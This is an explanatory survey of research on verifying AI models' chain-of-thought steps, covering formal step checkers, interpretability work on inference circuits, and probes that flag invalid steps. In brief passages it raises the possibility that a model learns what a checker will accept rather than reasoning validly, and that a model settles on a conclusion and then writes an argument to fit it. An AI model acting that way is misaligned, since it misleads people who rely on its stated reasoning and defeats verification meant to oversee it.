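A Lean proof may show that a conclusion is true without showing that the model's argument for it was valid. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, give an example in which a, m and c are natural numbers that add up to 12, and the task is to prove that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112. The human proof rewrites the expression as (a+1)(m+1)(c+1) − 13, which is largest when the three numbers are equal, so the maximum is 125 − 13 = 112. The Lean proof tries every combination of numbers up to 12, so it would succeed even if a model had made an algebra mistake in the first proof.

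To check the argument, then, one has to check its steps. Z3's test with a negated conclusion works for a single step too, with premises P and conclusion q:

$$P \models q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P \cup \{\neg q\} \text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

Suppose that everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles. Here are two steps that use this rule:

- Hattie has moral courage, so she stands up for her principles.
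- Hattie stands up for her principles, so she has moral courage.

There are four possible situations. For each step, we keep the rule and the stated fact about Hattie, negate the conclusion, and check whether all three can be true in any of the situations.

| Has courage | Stands up | "Courage, so stands up" | "Stands up, so courage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the negated conclusion excludes it | the negated conclusion excludes it |
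| yes | no | the rule excludes it | the rule excludes it |
| no | yes | the fact excludes it | **possible** |
| no | no | the fact excludes it | the fact excludes it |

The step from "Hattie has moral courage" to "Hattie stands up for her principles" is valid because it has no counterexample. The reverse step has one, since Hattie might stand up for her principles out of stubbornness instead. She may still have moral courage, but these premises don't establish it. A solver applies the same test to problems with far too many situations to list.

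### Checking mathematics with Lean

Safe applies step-by-step checking to mathematical solutions. GPT-4o reads a step, along with the problem and the earlier steps, and writes a Lean theorem that would justify it. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% reduction, and the model being checked writes that the original price was $36. The theorem assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and concludes that the original price is 36. DeepSeek-Prover makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, which Lean checks. Each step has one of four outcomes:

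- It needs no verification, in GPT-4o's judgement, perhaps because it only repeats something.
- GPT-4o fails to express it in Lean.
- Lean accepts a proof of the theorem.
- The theorem is well-formed, but no attempt proves it.

Liu and colleagues ran this on 43,652 steps from Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 problems. GPT-4o wrote well-formed theorems for 30,809 of the steps (about 71%), and the prover proved 25,017 of those theorems (81.2%). Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps it failed to prove.

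That is a modest difference, but a valid step can belong to a solution that goes wrong elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that Lean was wrong about 43.3% of the proved steps. The failures are harder to interpret because the step may be wrong, the theorem may misstate it, or the prover may have needed more than 16 attempts. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the theorems with the original steps, it rated 18.6% of the theorems as poor matches.

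Because of this noise, Safe doesn't reject solutions with unproved steps. A small neural network turns the sequence of outcomes into a score. Safe combines this with the score from a process reward model, which is trained to predict whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and uses the result to choose one of five solutions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 got 49.1% right with one solution, 58.1% when the best reward model chose among five, and 60.0% when Safe chose. The gain is useful, but the verdict on a whole solution is now a learned estimate, though one based partly on proofs.

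### Arguments with unstated premises

Outside mathematics, arguments often depend on unstated premises. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of the reasoning into logic and uses the Z3 solver to test whether it follows from what is already established. If it doesn't, a language model looks for extra premises in the source text or in common sense.

In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. One step in the chain of thought is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the step then passes. Later in the chain, the model applies a rule from the source document about children under 21 who live with a parent, and concludes that Charlie qualifies for a benefit.

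A step can fail in three ways. It is *untranslatable* if the system cannot express it in the supported logic, a *contradiction* if the established statements imply its negation, and *ungrounded* if the system finds no suitable premises that make it follow. Feng and colleagues say that "Charlie is at most 15" would be a contradiction, but this seems mistaken. The stated premises allow Charlie to be 17, so the claim doesn't follow, but they also allow him to be 14, so they don't contradict it. It should count as ungrounded unless the model supplies a premise that makes it follow.

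Such a premise always exists. For any premises P and conclusion q, the system could add "if P, then q" to make the step valid. In Charlie's case, it could add "nobody born in 2005 is older than 15 in 2023". The premise "if P, then q" is consistent with P unless P already implies that q is false. A system that could add any consistent premise would therefore accept every step whose conclusion doesn't contradict its premises, which is a test of consistency rather than validity.

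The value of the check therefore depends on which premises the system allows. Feng and colleagues used another language model to judge the premises. On SARA, a set of tax law questions, it rated 93.5% of the premises attributed to the source text as grounded there, but only 83.9% of the common-sense premises as acceptable.

The supplied premises greatly affect the results. The figures below, in per cent, are for chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Feng and colleagues report all the columns except the last, which is calculated from the others.

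| Dataset | Passed without supplied premises | Passed with them | Correct answers among passes | Correct answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 3.3 | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 2.9 | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA (tax law) | 0.6 | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 |

Not all of this increase is suspicious, because the system brings in the facts of the problem by the same route as common sense, and most ProofWriter premises come from the problem. The results were less reassuring when Feng and colleagues gave the model its errors and asked it to revise. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1% and the share of passes with correct answers fell from 94.1% to 90.1%. The model may have been spelling out steps that were fine all along, or it may have been learning what the checker would accept.

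Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the premises or the translation are correct. Even so, a list of an argument's hidden premises is useful to anyone who can judge them, because a false premise like "the sky is purple" is much easier to reject when it is written down.

### Checking while the model writes

Safe and VeriCoT check a solution only once it is complete, when one bad step may already have spoiled everything after it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it. A step consists of some context, an explanation and a conclusion. The prompt limits the explanation to linguistic bridges, such as "a father is a parent", and forbids using it to fill logical gaps. GPT-4o-mini translates the step, the solver Z3 tests it, and the step's score combines Z3's result with a check on the premises. If the score is too low, the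 model receives the error report and tries again from that point.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on FOLIO, the share of unverified steps fell from 75.6% to 27.8%, but answer accuracy did not improve, slipping from 79.3% to 77.6%. The percentages fit a test set of 116 problems, which would make the loss two answers.

Other results varied. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 54.3% to 79.9%, but on LogiQA, a set of reading comprehension questions, it fell from 61.9% to 54.5% even though the share of unverified steps dropped from 46.3% to 16.1%. Gemini's unverified share rose on three of the eight datasets, including SARA, where it went from 55.0% to 68.4%. Trivial steps also improve the score on this measure, because restating a premise is always valid.

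LogicTrack's finished chains can contain steps that never passed its checks. After two failed attempts at a step, the system keeps the better-scoring one and moves on. The language model that checks the premises is instructed to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts. Hu and colleagues also trained models on records of the system's backtracking. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 56.8% with the live checker to 68.1% after training, but training did not replace the checker, because the score that weights correct answers by their share of verified steps fell from 47.2% to 39.2%.

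### What a failed check means

"Not verified" can mean that a step is invalid, that it could not be translated, or that the solver could not decide. In VeriCoT's results on tax law questions, 79% of the chains that failed verification still had the correct answer, compared with 80% of all chains, so a failure may reveal little. Some of those correct answers presumably came from bad arguments, but the pass rate does not show how many.

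LogicTrack gives partial credit to undecided steps, because they may be correct but too hard for the solver. It gives no credit when the premises imply the negation of the conclusion. But in an ordinary invalid step, like the one from Hattie's behaviour to her moral courage, the premises imply neither the conclusion nor its negation. The published scoring rule doesn't specify how to score such a step. If it counts as undecided, LogicTrack gives partial credit to the kind of mistake it is supposed to catch.

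A better report would distinguish these cases. When the solver finds a counterexample, the report can include it so that the reader can decide whether the argument is bad or merely missing a premise. When the solver runs out of time, the reader has learned nothing about the argument. When translation fails, the solver hasn't tested the step.

### Training models to write checkable steps

Many of these difficulties come from trying to reconstruct the logic of ordinary prose. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, instead train the model to set out its logic explicitly. After reasoning in prose, the model writes a list of small steps. Each has a label, a conclusion in formal notation, the name of an inference rule, and the labels of the fewer than five premises or earlier steps that it depends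 on. The example about Hattie comes from one of their problems, where the first step looks like this:

- Label: s1
- Depends on: h3 (Hattie has moral courage) and h4 (everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles)
- Conclusion: Hattie stands up for her principles
- Rule: universal instantiation and modus ponens, which means applying the general rule to Hattie and drawing the consequence

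A prover checks every step. During training, the model receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes, but 0.3 if the answer is correct and any step fails. The model cannot use unstated premises, because it must list every dependency.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with rewards for verified steps and compared it with the same model trained mainly on whether its answers were correct. On the hard part of ProverQA, the comparison model got 91.3% of answers right, but only 22.0% of its solutions had both a correct answer and valid reasoning, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B. In one solution, it inferred "selfless" from "not self-centred", which the premises didn't support. The model rewarded for verified steps got 93.0% of answers right, and 76.1% of its solutions had both. On a harder set of problems, that share was 56.1%, compared with 11.9% for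 the comparison model.

This is good evidence that a model can reach many correct answers through bad reasoning, and that training with a checker can help remove much of that reasoning. It is weaker evidence about arguments in ordinary language, because the prompt gave the model every premise in formal notation as well as in English, which left almost nothing to translate. The prover also checks only the list of steps, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, may not cover everything in the prose. A solution can therefore pass every formal check and still contain a sentence that doesn't follow.

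## Looking for an inference procedure inside the model

A model can get the right answer without using logic. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained small models to read five implications, such as A → B and B → C, and to output 1 if a further implication follows from them and 0 if it doesn't. In an early version of the experiment, one model learned the task, but Maltoni and Ferrara found no trace inside it of the mechanism other models had used to chain implications. Further tests showed that it was counting letters. Every valid problem was a full chain of five implications, which uses six different letters, and every invalid problem had a seventh letter that broke the chain. This model would presumably reject a valid argument from A to E if an irrelevant implication such as G → H brought the total to seven.

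Reverse-engineering a model could show whether it deduces its answers or reaches them another way, such as by counting letters. Models using these two methods can give identical answers until someone thinks of a problem that separates them, but their internal computations differ even when their answers match. A general mechanism for deduction would also cover arguments nobody has checked. If part of the network takes any X and any "if X then Y" and produces Y, it should do so for a new argument about contract law as well as for the laboratory examples.

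Researchers have found many circuits in language models, but not all of them carry out inference. Some studies show only that the answer depends on certain parts of the network, because damaging those parts spoils it. Others find parts that look up a particular piece of information. To establish that a circuit applies an inference rule, researchers would have to show that it computes a conclusion that follows from the premises, whatever the premises are about.

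### How to test one part of a network

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the list for token i after layer ℓ, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term a comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each token it can draw on, then copies information from the tokens whose keys match the query. The term m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of units called neurons that processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

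The simplest test is ablation. Researchers replace the output of a head or neuron with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and see what gets worse. Activation patching is more selective, because it transfers one internal value from one run to another. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use prompts like "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is". The right answer is "True", because B is false. A corrupted version of the prompt makes B true, which changes the right answer to "False". The experiment then goes like this:

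1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the list for every token at every layer.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. Suppose it now gives "True" a probability of 10% and "False" 90%.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer, for one token, substitute the saved list. Let the rest of the run continue normally.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back towards "True".

The measure is the probability of "True" minus the probability of "False". If the patched run gives 70% for "True" and 30% for "False", the difference rises from −0.8 to 0.4, so the patch has an effect of 1.2.

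Patching the truth value of B before the first layer must restore the original answer, because only that word differs between the prompts. The position where patching has an effect in later layers is more informative. In Qwen3-8B, this position moved to the end of the bracketed expression in the middle layers and to the final "is" in the late layers.

If a patch at the closing bracket restores the answer, the saved list might contain the result, that C is true, or only the fact that B is false, with the logic still to be done. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the values of B and C both differ between the two prompts. One could instead patch from a prompt where A and B are both true but C = (A and B). If the list contains only the facts, this patch should change nothing, because the corrupted prompt has the same facts. A switch to "True" would be some evidence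 that the list contains the result.

### A small transformer that chains backwards

The clearest example of an inference procedure comes from a tiny model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal.

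Suppose the links include 4→8, 8→2, 2→5 and 5→9, along with side branches 4→13 and 8→11. The root is 4 and the goal is 9. The model must first choose between 8 and 13, and it cannot know which is right until it has traced the path back from 9. It does this in a single pass:

- Layer 1 copies the name of each parent to the position of its child, so that the token for 9 also carries 5. It copies the goal, 9, to the final position.
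- In layer 2, a head finds the link that ends in 9 and brings its parent, 5, to the final position.
- Layers 3, 4 and 5 do the same for 5, 2 and 8, which yields 2, then 8, then the root. The next node to write is therefore 8.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these "deduction heads". The heads implement an inference rule: if X leads to the goal and W links to X, then W leads to the goal. Applying this rule is also a lookup, because once a head has found the right link, no further computation is needed. The same is true of chaining implications, but not of reasoning with "or" and "not", where the model has to combine truth values. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that transformers can learn to find such paths through ordinary training, in a version of the task where the model writes out the backward path and then reverses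 it.

The evidence for the mechanism is unusually strong. If the head in layer ℓ really writes the node ℓ−1 links above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps, a method called causal scrubbing, and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

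Here L is the prediction error of the model with swapped outputs, the intact model, or random guessing. For paths of up to five links, nearly 100% survived.

When a path needs more steps than the model has layers, the model also traces parts of the path at spare token positions and merges the pieces. As a fallback, it raises the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This is a sensible guess on a long path, but it isn't a deduction. The model writes the next node the same way whether it has traced the path or guessed, so a reader cannot tell from the output which it did.

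Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the experiment and found two problems. The original code measured accuracy on single tokens instead of whole paths, and the trees were biased because every child off the main path had a higher number than its parent. After fixing both, they confirmed the mechanism, and the model still reached 99.9% accuracy. But models they had trained to predict only whether the goal was reachable scored 80–90% with the bias and 50–60% without it, so these models had mostly learned the bias.

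They also trained a two-layer model, without MLPs, to write out a chain of implications. After the model writes "A →", an attention head finds the implication that starts with A and copies its right-hand side, B. Another step finds the implication that starts with B. These heads placed over 99% of their attention on the correct source. Before giving its verdict, the model checks whether the letter it was asked about appears as a conclusion in the chain. This is very close to a readable proof procedure, though it works on single letters in fixed positions.

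### Implication chains in larger models

The models in the remaining studies had no special training for the task. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied Mistral-7B and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. A typical problem has two rules, "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", and three facts: P is true, Q is false and S is true. The model should begin its proof with P if the question is about R, and with S if it is about T. Changing only the letter in the question therefore gives a corrupted prompt that requires different rules and facts.

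Patching revealed four families of attention heads in the 9-billion-parameter model:

- Rule-locating heads match the letter in the question to the rule that has it as a conclusion. More than 85% of the attention of one such head went there.
- Mover heads carry this information to the position where the answer begins.
- Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts.
- Decision heads attend to the letter that the model should write first.

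Hong and colleagues then froze every other head at its value from the corrupted prompt. With just 13 heads working normally, the model kept 94% of its usual preference for the right letter over the wrong one. With any one of the families removed, it kept at most 17% and usually preferred the wrong letter.

The researchers confirmed that the rule-locating heads perform a lookup. Changing the order of the rules doesn't change the answer. But when they patched in only the attention keys from a prompt with the rules swapped, the model's preference for the right answer fell, and the rule-locating heads had the largest effect.

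The logic is harder to find. The two smaller models were tested only on "or", and in the example above a head could pick whichever of P and Q is true without representing what "or" means. The largest model was also tested on "and", and it has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" and strongly affect the answer. These heads may be part of an inference rule, but the experiments don't show what the model computes from the words.

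A model with a tidy mechanism can still be unreliable. The pretrained models wrote correct proofs only 70–86% of the time. Hong and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on the same task. These were nearly perfect, but their steps were much harder to disentangle.

### Eleven rules in four models

Chen and colleagues cover more logic. Their 11 categories of rule include De Morgan's laws (for example, "not both" means "not the one or not the other"), and some problems require two steps. They built 20,000 pairs of original and corrupted prompts in two versions, one with the facts first and one with the expression first. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen3 models on these prompts.

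To find out at which layers each part of the prompt matters, they ablated the model's processing of that part one layer at a time. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order persisted when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't just reflect word order. Information also gathered at tokens that close a unit of meaning, such as a truth value or the end of an expression. The harder a rule was for a model, the more its late layers still drew on the original truth values.

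Chen and colleagues sorted attention heads by where they attend. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, transmission heads move information within a part, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads lowered the probability difference between the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while ablating 64 heads without an assigned role raised it by 0.04. The roles were much less distinct in Mistral, which got worse even when heads without a role were ablated, and in Llama, where ablating the heads in any role caused about the same loss.

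The study located the stages and found a lookup for the facts, but it did not find the rule that turns "A is true" and "B is false" into a value for "not A or not B". That rule may well be in the MLPs, since Chen and colleagues say they know when these layers matter but not what they compute.

They also analysed only the pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. With the facts first, that was about 76% of pairs for the Qwen models but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral, when random guessing would give 25%. The findings therefore don't cover failures, and some of the Llama and Mistral successes may be luck. The failures would be worth studying, because a general procedure for evaluating logical expressions shouldn't produce the pattern of errors seen in Qwen3-14B. It answered every original De Morgan problem correctly, but only 54% of problems built on "A and not A", which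 is false whatever A is.

### Deduction that the model writes down

In the problems above, either the models had to answer at once or the analysis stopped at the first word of the proof. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) instead studies models as they write out a chain of deductions. In each step, the model names one or more known facts and a rule, then states the result. For example, it might combine fact A with rule 4 to derive D.

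The models were confident about most tokens. They were least certain when choosing a fact, deciding whether the step needed another fact, and choosing a rule. This fits the results from Selection-Inference, where the model drew inferences almost perfectly but often selected the wrong statements. So Nguyen and colleagues were looking for how the models select premises, not how they draw a conclusion from them.

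For each kind of choice, they made a corrupted prompt that changed the correct token, then patched individual heads. The heads that read facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers, and the heads that made the choices were in later ones. Llama-3.1-8B relied heavily on a single head to choose the rule. Restoring that head raised the probability of the right choice by more than 30 percentage points on average.

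When Nguyen and colleagues ablated about 3% of all heads, chosen for their roles in these decisions, the accuracy of the written steps fell to nearly zero. Removing the same number at random did far less damage. The ablated models kept the format of the proofs but filled it with nonsense. Microsoft's Phi-4 still gave the right final answer to 44.6% of PrOntoQA questions, but those have only two possible answers.

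This shows that the heads are necessary, but not that they select correctly. Even with all heads intact, Qwen3-8B got only about 65% of the steps right on the artificial problems, and Llama got about 50%. Removing the whole set also hurt performance on a general knowledge test more than removing random heads did, so the heads are probably not specific to deduction.

### Attribution graphs

A single head or neuron often does several unrelated jobs, so its role can be hard to describe. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers at Anthropic try to avoid this by studying a more interpretable copy of the model. They train a component called a cross-layer transcoder to approximate the output of the model's MLPs, using features that ideally each stand for one recognizable thing, such as Texas. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder, run this "replacement model" on a prompt, and build an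 attribution graph showing how the features affect each other and the output for that prompt.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. When the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows that it represents Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers could also manipulate this step. So the model reasons in several steps without writing them down, rather than just recalling "Austin" as a memorized answer.

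Each step is a lookup, though, and the facts come from the model's memory instead of from stated premises. The graph shows that the model combined two facts about Dallas and Texas, but not that it has a rule it would apply to any two premises of the same form. It's also unclear how closely the replacement matches the original, which is part of the larger problem of proving that an account of a mechanism is right.

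The same study found that the model plans ahead when it writes poetry. A model that can plan the end of a line might also settle on a conclusion first and then write an argument that leads to it, and a reader could not tell this from the text alone.

### Heuristics instead of an algorithm

A search for an inference procedure may find something else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, including two versions of Llama 3, do simple arithmetic such as "226 − 68 =". They patched in activations from unrelated problems such as "21 + 17 =" to find the parts of the model that matter, then tested the resulting circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages. In Llama3-8B, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. They call this figure the circuit's faithfulness, but it measures only how well the circuit reproduces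 the model's behaviour, not whether the circuit's method is correct.

The model combined many simple heuristics instead of using the subtraction method that children learn. In the later layers, the answer depended on about 200 neurons per layer, most of which respond to a simple pattern. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range, including the right answer, 158, but also 157 and 159. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers. No single neuron computes the right answer, but it gets the highest score because many neurons each add a little to it. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind.

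Such a system can be accurate on most problems and still have no procedure that guarantees it will get the next one right. If models deduce in the same way, reverse-engineering them might show precisely why their arguments are usually valid and sometimes not, but it would not provide the grounds for trust that Shanahan wanted.

Results on arithmetic don't establish whether models use an inference procedure for logic. Brinkmann and colleagues' model shows that a transformer can learn a real procedure, and attention heads are much better suited to matching a letter to a rule than to subtraction. But that model had both a procedure and a heuristic, and larger models may have many of each.

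### When a faulty mechanism wins

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found correct and incorrect mechanisms competing inside the same model. They gave seven models unfinished lines of code and tested whether the models would close the right number of brackets, from one to four. All seven were perfect with one or two, but most did badly with three or four.

The researchers examined what each attention head and neuron contributed directly to the scores of the four possible answers. In CodeLlama-7b, one head favoured the right answer almost 100% of the time, more often than the model as a whole, which averaged 96%.

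This can happen because the model adds the heads' contributions. Suppose the right answer is four brackets. One good head adds 3 points to "four" and 1 to "three", and five poor ones each add 0.5 to "four" and 1 to "three". The totals are 5.5 for "four" and 6 for "three", so the model gives the wrong answer even though the good head worked correctly.

Rai and colleagues tested this explanation by amplifying the more reliable heads. GPT-2 XL got 0% of the three- and four-bracket problems right before the change, and close to 100% after they amplified just ten heads. Evidently the model already had the necessary mechanisms, but something else had outweighed them.

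They call a mechanism "sound" if it is at least 70% accurate on more than one of the four versions of the task, which is a much weaker standard than validity. They also used artificial prompts, which they admit may exaggerate the benefit of their method. Amplification doesn't always help, and GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition. But the results show that a model can contain a good mechanism and still fail consistently.

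Patching finds the parts of a model that affect its answer, but these may include parts that reduce accuracy when strengthened. Rai and colleagues brought GPT-2 Medium's accuracy to about 100% by strengthening ten reliable heads. When they also strengthened five heads that a patching study had identified as part of the circuit, accuracy fell to 4%.

The same problem would arise for deduction. Suppose researchers found a circuit that applied a valid rule without error. Let $l_c(t)$ be the score that part c of the model contributes to token t. If the valid conclusion begins with t*, the model will prefer it to another token t only if

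$$\sum_c \big(l_c(t^*) - l_c(t)\big) > 0$$

The sum includes every part of the model, not just the circuit that applies the rule. To guarantee a valid output, one would have to show that the other parts never outweigh that circuit in favor of a competing token on any prompt that matters. Even this assumes that the parts simply add up, as Rai and colleagues do. An average of 94% or 96% over a set of test prompts falls far short of showing this. Nikankin and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, also left out the prompts that the model got wrong, where a faulty mechanism is most likely to have determined the output.

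Finding a valid mechanism therefore doesn't show that the model's arguments are valid. Anyone relying on a particular argument also needs evidence that the mechanism was active at each step and determined what the model wrote.

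## Can internal activity reveal an invalid step?

Researchers may be able to detect bad steps without working out how a model reasons. If a model's internal activity shows a characteristic pattern when it makes a mistake, they can train a detector to flag the steps where that pattern occurs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., ICLR 2026) describes such a detector, called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

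### How the detector works

Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on three kinds of problems: Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The model writes out a solution, and each step goes through four stages:

1. Transcoders replace the model's MLPs, much as in Anthropic's replacement model. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token.
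2. A program builds an attribution graph at the last token of the step.
3. The program keeps the parts of the graph with the most influence on the output and reduces them to a list of numbers. These include how many features remain, how strongly they are active, which layers they are in, how uncertain the model is about the next token, and how short the path is from the prompt to the output.
4. A classifier turns the numbers into a score for how likely the step is to be wrong.

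The list doesn't record what any feature means. The classifier can learn, for example, that errors tend to come with an unusual number of active features, but it can't check whether an addition feature is active when the model should be adding.

Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on steps labeled right or wrong. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged every step after being given the correct final answer. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, a program also checked whether the step preserved the value of the expression. Replacing (3 + 5) × 2 with 8 × 2 passes, because both equal 16. Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps on which the model and the program agreed. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because it's unclear whether a correct calculation with a wrong number should count as correct.

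### How well it ranks steps

The main measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong step higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Using a detector requires choosing a threshold, the score above which it flags a step, so Zhao and colleagues also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection. This is the share of correct steps that the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

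| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CRV | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| AUROC, best alternative | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| False-positive rate, CRV | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |
| False-positive rate, best alternative | 88.4% | 63.3% | 86.3% |

CRV beat all the alternatives, which were measures of the model's confidence and simpler detectors that read its internal states. Its advantage was clearest on arithmetic.

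It's less clear what CRV detects. A graph built at the last token of a step shows how the model chooses what to write after the step, when any mistake is already in the text. Zhao and colleagues also tried building the graph just before the model began the step. This lowered the AUROC on arithmetic to 86.0% but made no difference on GSM8K (70.3%). On word problems, then, CRV may be detecting that the model is having difficulty, rather than that the particular step is wrong.

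The detector also transferred poorly between tasks. It scored only 57.0% on GSM8K after training on arithmetic, and 44.4% after training on Boolean problems. The second score is worse than guessing, so the patterns it had learned to treat as errors in Boolean problems were, if anything, signs of correct steps in GSM8K. A classifier trained on all three sets did about as well on arithmetic and GSM8K as classifiers trained on each task alone, but it scored 65.2% on Boolean problems, compared with 75.9% for the classifier trained only on those. If CRV were detecting invalidity itself, one would expect it to transfer better between tasks.

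### Most flags are false alarms

Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps in the data are wrong, or 20 in every 10,000. When CRV is set to detect 95% of wrong steps, it catches 19 of those 20, but it also flags 79.2% of the correct steps, which is about 7,900. A flagged step therefore has about a 1 in 417 chance of being wrong, compared with 1 in 500 for a step picked at random.

In general, if a share π of steps is wrong, the detector catches a share d of them, and it flags a share f of the correct steps, then the share of flags that are right is

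$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

For 10,000 steps of each kind, this gives:

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 20 | 120 | 660 |
| Wrong steps flagged | 19 | 114 | 627 |
| Correct steps flagged | 7,900 | 3,660 | 7,440 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.24% | 3.0% | 7.8% |

A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Averaged over all detection rates, 1.0% of flags are correct for Boolean steps, 28.9% for arithmetic and 14.3% for GSM8K.

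The 0.2% figure probably understates how often the model's steps are wrong. Zhao and colleagues generated 10,000 Boolean expressions at each of the three harder levels, and the model's accuracy at those levels implies about 3,900 wrong final answers. The reasoning behind each should contain at least one wrong step, but the finished dataset has only about 250. Requiring the judge and the program to agree seems to have removed most of the errors, and those that remain may be the easiest to recognize. Even if 3% of the steps were wrong, fewer than 4% of the detector's flags would be right at the same detection and false-positive rates.

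### Simpler probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes for its tokens) as input, without transcoders or graphs. Zhao and colleagues tested two kinds of probe, which had AUROCs of only 53–56%. Probes worked much better on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where they predicted whether an answer that a model reached partway through its chain of thought was correct. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 84% on competition mathematics and 67% on logic puzzles. For a larger model, it exceeded 90% on a harder mathematics contest.

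The models' training may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues got much worse results when they probed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that CRV uses. They suggest that models develop the signal when they learn to write long chains of thought.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) got good results in *ReProbe* from Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off. About 6% of its steps on GSM8K were wrong, a similar share to that in Zhao and colleagues' data. Averaged over detection rates, up to 67% of the probe's flags were correct, compared with 14.3% for CRV. The two studies used different models and labels, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a probe can detect many bad steps without an attribution graph.

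Zhao and colleagues' probes also seem to have been weak. They used the hidden states from a single layer, chosen by performance on a validation set, and averaged them over each step. For Boolean problems and GSM8K, this was layer 0, which represents the tokens in a step but contains none of the model's computation on them. Ni and colleagues used about 32,000 solutions to train a small transformer that read every layer at every token.

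The tasks also differed. Zhang and colleagues predicted whether answers were right, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe can do this partly by detecting which questions are hard. In that study, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty, though they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

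*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar early signal. Its probe used only the first step to predict whether a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's solution would end in a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 79%. The solution may not contain an invalid step that early. The probe picked up more than the problem's difficulty, since wrong solutions tended to get higher error scores than correct solutions to the same problem.

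Nobody seems to have run all these probes on the same steps with the same labels, so it's hard to say how much each difference matters.

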